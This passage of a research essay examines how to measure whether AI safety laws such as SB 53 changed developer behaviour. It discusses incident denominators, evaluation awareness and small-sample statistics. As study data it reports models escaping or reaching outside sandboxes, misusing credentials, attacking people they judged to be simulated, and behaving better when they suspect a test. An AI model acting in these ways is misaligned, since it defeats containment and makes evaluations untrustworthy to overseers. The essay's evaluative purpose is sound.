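| Models can do more harm | Up | Dangerous abilities score higher | Up, because there are more risks to rule out |
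| People use them more | Up | No direct effect | Slightly up, because there is more monitoring to report |
| Tests measure something different | Down, if models hide their actions better | Behaviour looks safer than it is | Up, because new tests need explaining |

Better training can push the other way and make an abler model safer, so the table shows tendencies, not rules.

All three routes should make system cards longer, and so should SB 53. The Mythos Preview card has 245 pages, according to *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blog post about it. It came out three months after SB 53 took effect, but it also described a much more capable model. The card's contents may be more informative than its length. It has a section on the welfare of the model itself, which neither SB 53 nor the EU obligations require. If the welfare pages have grown as fast as the pages on catastrophic risk, the law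 is unlikely to explain the growth.

### When the count triples and the rate falls by 70%

Suppose developers report 4 incidents in the year before a law and 12 in the year after, while use of AI agents grows from 1 million to 10 million hours.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 12 | +200% |
| Hours of use, in millions | 1 | 10 | +900% |
| Incidents per million hours | 4 | 1.2 | −70% |

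An opponent of the law could accurately cite the count, and a supporter the rate, but neither figure isolates the law's effect. To measure that effect, we need to know what the second year's rate would have been without the law.

| What would have happened without the law | Rate per million hours | Incidents | Law's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents do more damage per hour | 8 | 80 | 68 fewer |
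| Only the amount of use changes | 4 | 40 | 28 fewer |
| Most of the new use is low-risk | 1.2 | 12 | None |
| The new use is lower-risk still | 1 | 10 | 2 more |

Dividing by hours adjusts only for growth in use. The rate can still fall because new users are doing less risky work, such as drafting emails instead of testing computer security, or rise because agents have become able to break into systems that used to keep them out. Crediting the law with the whole 70% fall assumes the second row, in which an average hour of use would have stayed as risky as before without the law.

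### Which denominator, and who has the figures

The right denominator depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much harm AI causes should use the raw count of incidents. For the safety of a typical use, incidents per completed task would be better than incidents per hour, because the amount of work an agent does in an hour keeps changing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that these models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous versions. If an agent completes 30% more tasks in an hour and its incidents per task stay the same, its incidents per hour still rise by 30%.

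Dividing by the number of users works worse for agents, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as a company that runs a hundred agents overnight.

The natural denominator for containment failures is the number of runs in which the model had a chance to escape. The incidents of summer 2026 show how much this choice matters. The counts below come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

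| What the searchers counted | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, with internet access | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's security test runs that might have had internet access | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| All the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 between the second row and the third, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. If a developer reported the narrow rate one year and the broad rate the next, its safety would seem to have improved enormously.

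Researchers also have to choose how to count refusals. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. iFeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that in the weakest sandbox Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, its escape rate was 0.36 × 45%, or about 16%. If the earlier models never refused, the apparent threefold increase almost disappears.

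Developers hold most of the data for these denominators. Anthropic reported in September that it had found one group of unwanted actions, which the model took to finish users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That could mean almost 1,000 such responses in 10 million, or almost 100,000 in a billion. To use such a rate, an outsider would need to know how many responses the company monitored and how it chose them. The European Commission could request these figures under its new powers to obtain documents, but university researchers depend on what companies volunteer.

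### A fall from 39% to 3% in five months

Anthropic tests its models in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

The system card for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. SB 53 and the EU obligations were the same on both dates, but the EU gained the power to issue fines in between, on 2 August. A researcher who compared the two models would find a 92% fall in misbehaviour and might attribute it to the fines.

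XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested after the incident at AISI, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. The threat of fines could have prompted better training, but so could embarrassment over the summer's incidents.

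Training can have large effects without any change in the law. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview all involved early versions, before Anthropic had applied its most effective training. Anthropic produced those versions and the finished model within a short time.

The result also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what is probably the same test, in which models get routine tasks and something useful is placed just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misuse what they find far less often than earlier models did. A study that counted every reach outside the sandbox would report a much higher rate than one that counted only misuse.

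Mythos 5.2 looks worse than earlier models in AISI's test and better in Anthropic's, but the two tests measure different things. AISI measured whether the model could escape when told to, and Anthropic measured whether it would escape during an ordinary task. Capability growth raises AISI's figure almost automatically. A law that led developers to train their models more carefully would mainly lower Anthropic's figure, so that figure is the better place to look for such an effect, provided that the model doesn't behave well only because it suspects a test.

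### When the model suspects a test

That proviso is serious. In one of the tests in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Rathod reports 29% for Mythos Preview, the April model. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that test awareness tripled in half a year.

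cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more consistent series. For each transcript in Anthropic's behavioural audit, an investigator looks at signals inside the model, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. This happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These are lower than AISI's 96% partly because a model can wonder whether it is in a test without acting on the thought.

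Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, u its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect one, and w the rate when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − a)·u + a·w

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If the share of test runs in which it suspects a test rises from 30% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 7.3% to 1.9%. Its behavior in real use would stay the same, assuming it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

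We can apply the same formula to the sandbox results. We assume that Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves at the same 39% rate when it doesn't suspect a test but never misbehaves when it does. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of runs, its measured rate would be 1.6%, so awareness could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%. If it suspected a test in 43% of runs, the measured rate would be 22%, and awareness would explain less than half of the fall. Both awareness figures come from other tests, so this only shows how much the result depends on a number we don't know. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour.

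Researchers could estimate this by running the same scenario in versions that look more or less like a test. They could also examine the model's internal activity. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But independent testers under the current laws don't have access to the model's internals.

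### Running the same tests on old and new models

The most obvious remedy is for researchers to run the same set of tests on old and new models under the same conditions. This avoids the problem that the transparency index had in 2025, when most of its questions changed. Anthropic's sandbox test already works this way within one company.

The test conditions have to include the instructions the model receives. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at the point of use, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could make models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. A developer might respond to a law by changing these instructions without changing the model. It would be best to run the battery twice, once with standard instructions and once with the ones the developer uses in its products.

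But a fixed set of tests becomes less useful as models improve. METR's 38 tasks were among its hardest, yet they were no longer enough to find the limits of Mythos 5. A safety test has the same problem when almost every model passes it. The usual solution is to add harder tests every year and keep some of the old ones, so that results can be compared from one year to the next.

Failing a safety test is also stronger evidence than passing one. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a dangerous property during a test leaves the same record as a model without it. Failures are harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that in simulated reruns of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It frequently did so even in situations where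 it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A rise in misbehaviour on a fixed set of tests after a law would therefore be stronger evidence of a real change than an equal fall.

Even a perfect battery measures the whole difference between two models, which includes capability, training methods and any effect of the law.

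### Comparing models of equal capability

A researcher could instead compare equally capable models from before and after the law. For example, a developer's small 2026 model might be as capable as its best 2025 model.

| | Ability score | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, 2025 | 60 | 8% |
| Best model, 2026 | 90 | 9% |
| Small model, 2026 | 60 | 4% |

Comparing the best models suggests that safety got slightly worse. Between models of equal ability, however, misbehaviour halved, so something other than capability improved. The law might have caused this, but so might a year of research into safer training, or the small model having learned from the large one's answers.

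It is also hard to tell whether two models are equally capable. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged", meaning a system can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Two models with the same average score could differ greatly in hacking skill, which matters more for a sandbox test than skill in chemistry.

The newest models may have no match. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, so no public model from before SB 53 can show how an equally capable one would have behaved without the law. The method works best for models of middling capability, which limits its use for studying laws that are mainly about the strongest models.

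Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Sending the same requests to both would rule out capability as the cause of any difference and could show what the safeguards achieve. Comparing real misuse would be less useful, because Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. The same laws apply to both versions, so the comparison can't show whether a law led Anthropic to add the safeguards.

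### When developers advance at different speeds

Difference-in-differences removes anything that changes every developer's score by the same amount at the same time. In the equation from the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the term λₜ, called a period effect, did this for each date. If a new training method made every developer's models more capable by the same amount, and capability had the same effect on everyone's safety scores, the period effect would account for the resulting change in scores.

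Suppose instead that the models of a developer covered by the law gain ability three times as fast as those of a developer that isn't. Each 10-point gain in ability raises the rate of misbehaviour by 1 percentage point, and the law lowers it by 2 percentage points.

| Invented changes | Under the law | Outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ability score | +30 | +10 |
| Misbehaviour due to capability | +3 | +1 |
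| Misbehaviour due to the law | −2 | 0 |
| **Observed change in misbehaviour** | **+1** | **+1** |

Difference-in-differences gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the law appears to have had no effect. The period effect removes only the 1 point that both developers share, and the faster developer's extra 2 points offset the law's benefit.

The capabilities of covered and uncovered developers may normally advance at different speeds. The laws' compute thresholds single out developers that train the largest models, and those developers can use their models to speed up their research. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. Developers with weaker models would presumably gain less, so the capability gap could widen every year.

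Researchers can try to correct for this by adding capability to the equation:

Yᵢₜ = τDᵢₜ + κCᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the misbehaviour of developer i's model at time t, and D is 1 if the law binds the developer at that time and 0 otherwise. C is the model's ability score, and κ is the change in misbehaviour for each extra point of ability. The other terms are the developer's usual level, the period effect and random variation. In the example, κ is 0.1. The adjustment subtracts 3 points from the first developer's change and 1 from the second's, which leaves −2 and 0. The estimated effect τ is therefore −2, which is correct.

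In practice, a researcher would have to estimate κ from poor data. Nearly all the most capable models come from developers under the law, so there is little evidence of how equally capable models behave outside it. The estimate would rely on linear extrapolation from weaker models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and this method would miss such a change.

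### When the law changes capability itself

Statistical adjustment has a deeper problem if the law affects how capable the models are. A developer might delay a release to finish its tests, withhold its strongest model, or remove dangerous knowledge from it. Capability is then partly a mediator, just as voluntary practice can be:

law → capability → incidents

Suppose a developer would have released a model with a capability score of 80, which would have caused 8 incidents per million tasks. Because of the law, it releases a weaker model with a score of 60, which causes 6. The law has prevented 2 incidents per million tasks. But a researcher who adjusts for capability will compare this model with others that score 60 and aren't under the law. If those also cause 6 incidents per million tasks, the estimated effect is zero, because the adjustment excludes any reduction in incidents that came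 from releasing a weaker model.

An estimate that adjusts for capability can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the law slows every developer it binds, and more reckless developers advance faster because they are reckless. A developer that reaches a capability score of 60 under the law is then likely to be more reckless than one that reaches 60 without it, so comparing models of equal capability makes the law seem to increase danger. This can happen even if the law's only effect is the delay, and collecting more data doesn't help unless some of it measures recklessness.

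Whether to adjust for capability therefore depends on the question. A researcher who wants to estimate the law's total effect on incidents, including any it prevents by holding back a model, shouldn't adjust for the capability of models that the law may have influenced. To find out whether the law made models safer at a given level of capability, the researcher does need some adjustment, but the estimate will leave out the benefits of delay, and the researcher will have to argue that developers' recklessness isn't distorting it.

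There is little sign so far that these laws have delayed or limited models. GovAI found no delayed or withheld public releases in the EU in early 2026, so delays caused by the law are probably a small problem for studies of that period. The problem could become large if the Commission restricts a model, or if a developer removes one of a model's abilities to avoid the heavier duties.

As with voluntary commitments, it is safer to adjust only for factors that predate the signing. For SB 53, a researcher could compare developers whose best models were similarly capable before September 2025. But those capability scores would be more than a year old by the time Mythos 5.2 came out, and the developers' capabilities may have diverged widely since then for reasons unrelated to the law.

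## How strong can a conclusion be with about a dozen developers?

Even a comparison without confounders can show a difference by chance, especially with only about a dozen developers. The datasets often look much larger than that. Zhu coded 710 commitments but could compare only eight revisions, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered one company. SB 53 applies to a whole company rather than to individual sentences or test runs, and one decision by the company can change hundreds of sentences at once.

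### A thousand sentences from twelve companies

Observations that share influences form a cluster, and a "clustered" standard error allows for those shared influences. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the study design determines whether to cluster, and that clustering is needed when whole groups receive a treatment together. Under an AI law, each company is such a group.

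If every company contributes the same number of observations, then

correct variance = naive variance × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of observations per company, and ρ is the share of all variation that comes from differences between companies. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose a researcher codes 100 sentences from each of twelve developers, six under a law and six outside it, and about half of the sentences contain a firm commitment. If the 1,200 sentences were independent, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and a 10-point gap would be about 3.5 standard errors. But if ρ, the correlation between sentences from the same developer, is 0.2, the variance is 20.8 times as large and the standard error is 13.2 points, which is more than the gap itself.

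Doubling the number of companies would reduce the standard error from 13.2 to 9.3 points, while coding ten times as many sentences from each company would only reduce it to 12.9. Comparing each company with its own past also helps, because it removes the effect of stable habits, but a company that hires a new policy team after the law starts may still change all its documents together.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed how misleading it can be to treat related observations as independent. They made up laws, assigned each to 25 random US states starting in a random year, and estimated its "effect" on the wages of about 540,000 women. Since the laws didn't exist, only about 5% should have appeared to have a statistically significant effect. With no correction, 67.5% did. Correcting for influences shared by women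 in the same state and year only lowered this to 44%, because a state's wages in one year also resemble its wages in the next.

One of their remedies was to reduce each state's data to one average before the law and one after it, which worked well with as few as ten states. A researcher could do the same with developers. Twelve developers would then provide twelve before-and-after changes, however many documents or test runs went into each average.

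Clustering by company isn't enough if the law covers very few companies or leaves very few uncovered. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated a treatment with no effect and tested it with a common formula that estimates each group's variation separately. With 100 untreated units and five treated ones, the test found a significant effect 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With one treated unit, it did so 84% of the time. The model fits a lone treated unit exactly, so the formula estimates that the unit's result has no noise. A lone untreated company among many covered ones would cause the same problem.

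### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids this formula. The researcher calculates the difference between covered and uncovered companies, then reassigns the labels "covered" and "uncovered" in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of all these groupings, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real difference.

With N companies, of which k are uncovered, the number of groupings is

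N! ÷ [k! × (N − k)!]

The p-value can't be smaller than one divided by this number.

| Uncovered | Covered | Groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 6 | 28 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
| 6 | 6 | 924 | 1/924 = 0.001 |

With one uncovered company among eight, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level, however much the law changed the other seven. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that a study with a single treated unit needs at least about 20 untreated ones to reach that level. Twelve developers can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways. Because the groups are equal in size, swapping them gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so a researcher who counts differences in both directions can't get a p-value below 2/924.

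The comparison of five American and three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index gave an estimated effect of +0.22 points for SB 53. There are 56 ways to split the eight companies into groups of five and three, and 14 of them give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.25, which means that a difference at least this large would occur a quarter of the time if SB 53 had no effect and companies were assigned to the two groups at random.

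But permuting the labels assumes that any of the companies could have been the covered ones, whereas SB 53 selects companies by compute and revenue. Large developers may have been changing differently anyway, and permutation can't separate that difference from the law's effect. The researcher could limit the swaps to companies of similar size, but with two covered and two uncovered companies of that size, there are only six groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

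The test also assumes that scores are equally noisy at every company. A developer that releases one model a year will probably have a more erratic score than one that releases ten. If the erratic developer is the only one outside the law, a large difference may just be noise. The test's null hypothesis is that the law had no effect on any company. If the law helped some companies and harmed others equally, the average effect would be zero, but the test could still give a small p-value too often.

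### Borrowing noise from untreated groups

Economists face similar problems when a single state changes its law. Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, start from the fact that an estimate based on one treated group is

estimate = true effect + noise in the treated group − average noise in the untreated groups

The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of untreated groups grows, but the noise in the treated group remains. We can't tell from one observation how large that noise typically is. Conley and Taber therefore look at how much the untreated groups' outcomes changed while their laws stayed the same, and assume that the treated group's noise has the same spread.

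Conley and Taber's example is a scholarship programme in Georgia and its effect on college enrolment. The data cover 34,902 young people in 42 states (counting the District of Columbia), but only Georgia had the programme. The estimated effect was 7.8 percentage points. Ordinary clustering by state gave a seemingly precise 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points, but their method gave −1.0 to 20.7, which is compatible with no effect.

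The method worked there because researchers could estimate ordinary noise from 41 untreated groups. Frontier AI has very few untreated developers because the law covers most of them. A researcher could try to estimate the noise from the covered companies instead, but their changes also include the effect of the law. If that effect differs between companies, we can't separate it from noise.

### Flipping signs

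The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced in 2008, creates thousands of artificial datasets from the real one:

1. Fit a model that assumes the law had no effect, and record how far each observation is from the model's prediction.
2. Toss a coin for each company. On heads, keep all its deviations as they are. On tails, reverse the sign of every one.
3. Add the deviations back to the predictions and estimate the law's "effect" in this artificial dataset, divided by its standard error.
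4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these artificial results that are larger in size than the real one.

Flipping all of a company's deviations together preserves their similarity, so the method often works when ordinary clustering doesn't. MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters*, explain why the method fails when only one group is treated. The result then depends almost entirely on that group, and each coin flip can only keep or reverse that group's deviations. Nearly every artificial result is therefore about as large as the real one, and the test almost never finds an effect. A variant that includes the law's estimated effect in step 1 finds effects far too often.

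In their simulations with 14 groups, both versions failed when only one group was treated and also when 13 were. The same should be true of a before-and-after comparison in which a law reaches every covered company on one day, because the calculation reduces to comparing two sets of changes. Coin tosses also produce few distinct datasets when there are few companies. Eight companies allow 256 patterns, half of which mirror the other half. For 11 or fewer groups, MacKinnon and Webb recommend random multipliers with more than two possible values, which give finer p-values but no new information about a lone company.

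*Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few groups, the method seems to need "rather restrictive homogeneity conditions", meaning that the groups' characteristics must have similar distributions. A frontier laboratory and a small start-up are unlikely to meet these conditions.

A related test flips the signs of the estimated effects at the treated companies. According to Alvarez and colleagues, it needs at least six treated companies to reach the 5% significance level. SB 53 definitely or probably covers six of the developers discussed earlier, so the test is barely possible. But its usual form also needs many untreated companies, so that their average has almost no noise.

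### Building a comparison company

When no single untreated company resembles the treated one, a researcher can try comparing it with a weighted average of several. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used this approach in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* to study a tobacco control programme that California began in 1988. They chose a weighted average of other states that closely matched California before the programme, then used it to estimate what would have happened in California without the programme. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person each year than this "synthetic California".

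If company 1 is treated, the estimated effect at time t is

Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + …)

Each w is the weight of one untreated company. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so the mix lies between the companies in it. This prevents the researcher from extrapolating far beyond the data, but it leaves some companies with no possible match.

In the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.67, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 1.12, 1.02 and 0.98. No weighted average of those three scores can exceed 1.12, so none can match Anthropic's. A mix of 80% Z.ai and 20% DeepSeek matches Meta's 1.10, but half a year earlier the same mix would have scored 0.57, when Meta scored 1.06. Because the mix matches Meta at only one of those two times, there is little reason to believe that the mix and Meta would have moved together afterwards.

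Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic controls when the match is poor. They also call for a record before the law that is long relative to the size of the random fluctuations, and two editions of an index are far too few. Spillover biases the method just as it biases difference-in-differences. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that perfunctory applications may produce misleading estimates. That is a risk here because the software would produce weights and a chart even from so short a record.

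### How far from parallel could the trends have been?

The methods above mostly deal with chance. Difference-in-differences also assumes parallel trends. Researchers often check whether the groups' trends differed significantly before the law, and many take the lack of a significant difference as support for the assumption.

With a dozen companies, finding no significant difference between those trends is only weak evidence that they were the same. Suppose the gap between covered and uncovered companies grew by 2 points before a law, with a standard error of 3. That growth isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. If the gap then grows by 6 points after the law, a trend already under way could explain all of it. Fewer companies mean a larger standard error, so smaller datasets are more likely to pass this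 check even when the trends differ.

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed asking how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result. As *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes their main version, the researcher assumes that

departure after the law ≤ M × largest departure before it

A departure is the amount by which one group's change differs from the other's for reasons unrelated to the law. If M is 0, the trends are exactly parallel. If M is 1, the departure after the law can be as large as the largest one before it. The possible effects below assume an estimated effect of 6 points and a largest earlier departure of 2 points, and they ignore random error.

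| M | Largest departure allowed | Possible effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 to 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 to 12 |

The result holds until M reaches 3. With random error, it would fail at a lower M. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that this method's intervals tend to widen when researchers know less about the earlier trends, whereas the conventional check becomes easier to pass.

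Published results can be much more fragile than this example. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, the average effect on daily comments loses statistical significance once M exceeds 0.30, meaning that a departure about a third as large as the largest earlier one would put the finding in doubt.

Another version allows for trends that were already diverging. As *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains, it extends the earlier drift in a straight line and limits how far the gap may bend away from that line. If the gap had been growing by 2 points per period, the starting estimate would be 6 − 2 = 4 points, and the researcher would ask how sharp a bend could explain those 4 points.

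To apply the first version to SB 53 and the AI Safety Index, we have to leave out Alibaba, which has no score in the first edition. This raises the estimated effect from 0.22 to 0.31. Between the two 2025 editions, the American companies gained 0.47 points less than Z.ai and DeepSeek. If M is 1, the law's effect could be anywhere from −0.15 to +0.78, and the range includes zero once M reaches about 0.67. The range doesn't account for random error, and its benchmark is a single earlier period. Newsom signed the law during that period, so some of the 0.47 could be a response to it.

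### Sixty ways to find an effect

A researcher studying these laws could reasonably choose among five indicators, three legal dates and four comparison groups, which allow at least 60 analyses. Even if the laws had no effect, about three of the 60 would look significant at the 5% level. Someone who published only those three could appear to have strong evidence that the laws had an effect, even though every calculation was correct.

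This can happen even when researchers are honest. For example, both ways of classifying xAI in the comparison of signatories are defensible, but a researcher who has seen the result of each may find the reasons for one more convincing.

The usual correction requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 60 tests would need a p-value below 0.0008. A permutation test comparing three companies with five can't produce a p-value below 0.018, and even six against six can't go below 0.001. With so few companies, no result from these tests could meet the corrected threshold, so the researcher has to run fewer tests.

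Researchers can commit to a design by pre-registering it, which means publishing a dated plan before seeing the outcomes, with the estimand, the main indicator, the legal date, the companies in each group and the test. For these laws, the plan should also cover how to classify awkward cases such as xAI, which of a company's documents count, and what happens if a company stops answering surveys or merges with another. Abadie and colleagues make a similar case for synthetic control, because researchers can choose the weights without looking at data from after the law. They cite the view that staying blind to the consequences of design choices promotes "research honesty".

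The plan must also specify the statistical method, since several may be defensible. Alvarez and colleagues suggest choosing the method with the most credible assumptions, or reporting the largest p-value from the credible methods. Reporting the largest p-value is cautious, but with few companies it may leave almost no chance of detecting a real effect.

It is partly too late to write an analysis plan in advance for SB 53's first year, because anyone who has read the 2026 scores can write a plan that fits them. Researchers could still commit to a way of analysing data that nobody has collected yet, such as scores of archived documents, or to a study of the Illinois audits that begin in 2028. If they find an unexpected pattern, they can report it as a finding that wasn't in the plan and test it on later data.

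## What other evidence could tie a change to a law, and what data would allow a better test?

A dozen developers are too few for most statistical tests, but researchers can examine each developer's documents, the dates of its decisions and the accounts of people who witnessed them. When Microsoft replaced its six-monthly framework review with a yearly one, it cited regulatory obligations as the reason in its changelog. For that one change, the entry is better evidence of a legal cause than any average over a dozen companies. Political scientists, who often study a single revolution or treaty, call this approach process tracing. The researcher works out what evidence to expect if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

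Stephen Van Evera sorted such clues into kinds of test in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), and David Collier explains their use in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out. If SB 53 led a developer to add a chapter to its framework, somebody there must have known about the bill before writing the chapter, which rules out a chapter from 2023. A chapter from December 2025 would pass, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 led to it, because almost anything a developer wrote that month would pass too.

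Passing a "smoking-gun test" nearly proves an explanation. An example would be an email showing that a manager approved a new safety test only because SB 53 requires it. Most decisions never produce such an email, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the law had no effect.

### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a trace should change a researcher's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the trace if the law was the cause ÷ chance of the trace if it wasn't)

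Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that SB 53 caused a developer to publish its risk assessments. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The researcher then finds evidence that would be four times as likely if the law was the cause as if it was not. This multiplies the odds by four, to about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 0.63. The law is now the more likely explanation, but there is still a probability of about 0.37 that something else was responsible.

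The table applies the same rule to three invented traces, each time starting from 0.3.

| Trace | Chance of it if the law was the cause | Chance of it otherwise | Probability if found | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Fourfold evidence | 40% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The ratio of four is a judgement, and a ratio of two would give a probability of 0.46, while a ratio of eight would give 0.77. An analyst could also count the same evidence twice. If a company credits SB 53 in both a system card and a blog post, multiplying by four for each would raise the probability to 0.87, but the same communications team may have written both.

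### Which traces are worth most

This ranking of evidence from strongest to weakest is rough, because a frank remark in a changelog can be stronger evidence than a vague interview.

| Trace | Why it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records from the time of the decision | They can show what the company planned before the law and why it changed course | Whether the file is complete and staff carried out the decision |
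| Staff testimony | Staff know which tests they ran and who asked for them | Faulty memory, loyalty or a grudge |
| A change only to what the law requires | A general improvement would usually reach further | Other pressure on the same items, such as a recent accident |
| A document that names the law | It shows that the company connected the two | Whether it would have done the same anyway |
| Wording copied from the statute | It shows that the writer had the law in mind | Whether anything except the wording is new |

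Anthropic's compliance framework names SB 53, for example, although the company says that much of it describes what it had done for years.

A change that goes beyond the law suggests a different cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI also asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, which it would be unlikely to do if SB 53 already required this. The pause came about a month after the Hugging Face breach and more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, so the breach is the more likely cause. OpenAI's own policy may also have led to the pause, because Astra had reached one of its safety thresholds.

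OpenAI's request may also have a commercial motive. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the rules might be needed.

The biggest gap in the public evidence is whether companies' practices changed along with their written policies. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public of constant oversight while missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, anyone who scored OpenAI's documents in early 2026 gave it credit for safeguards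 that were not working.

Internal records could settle such questions, but even the state has struggled to get them. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case goes ahead, each side can normally demand documents from the other, and some may become public. Researchers should then look for plans from before September 2025, because the signing of SB 53 can't have caused a test that was already in the budget for 2026.

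Staff may be reluctant to talk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. Researchers could ask outside testers instead. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. Asking the same testers the same questions every year would give researchers a record of practice that doesn't depend on what companies publish.

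### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

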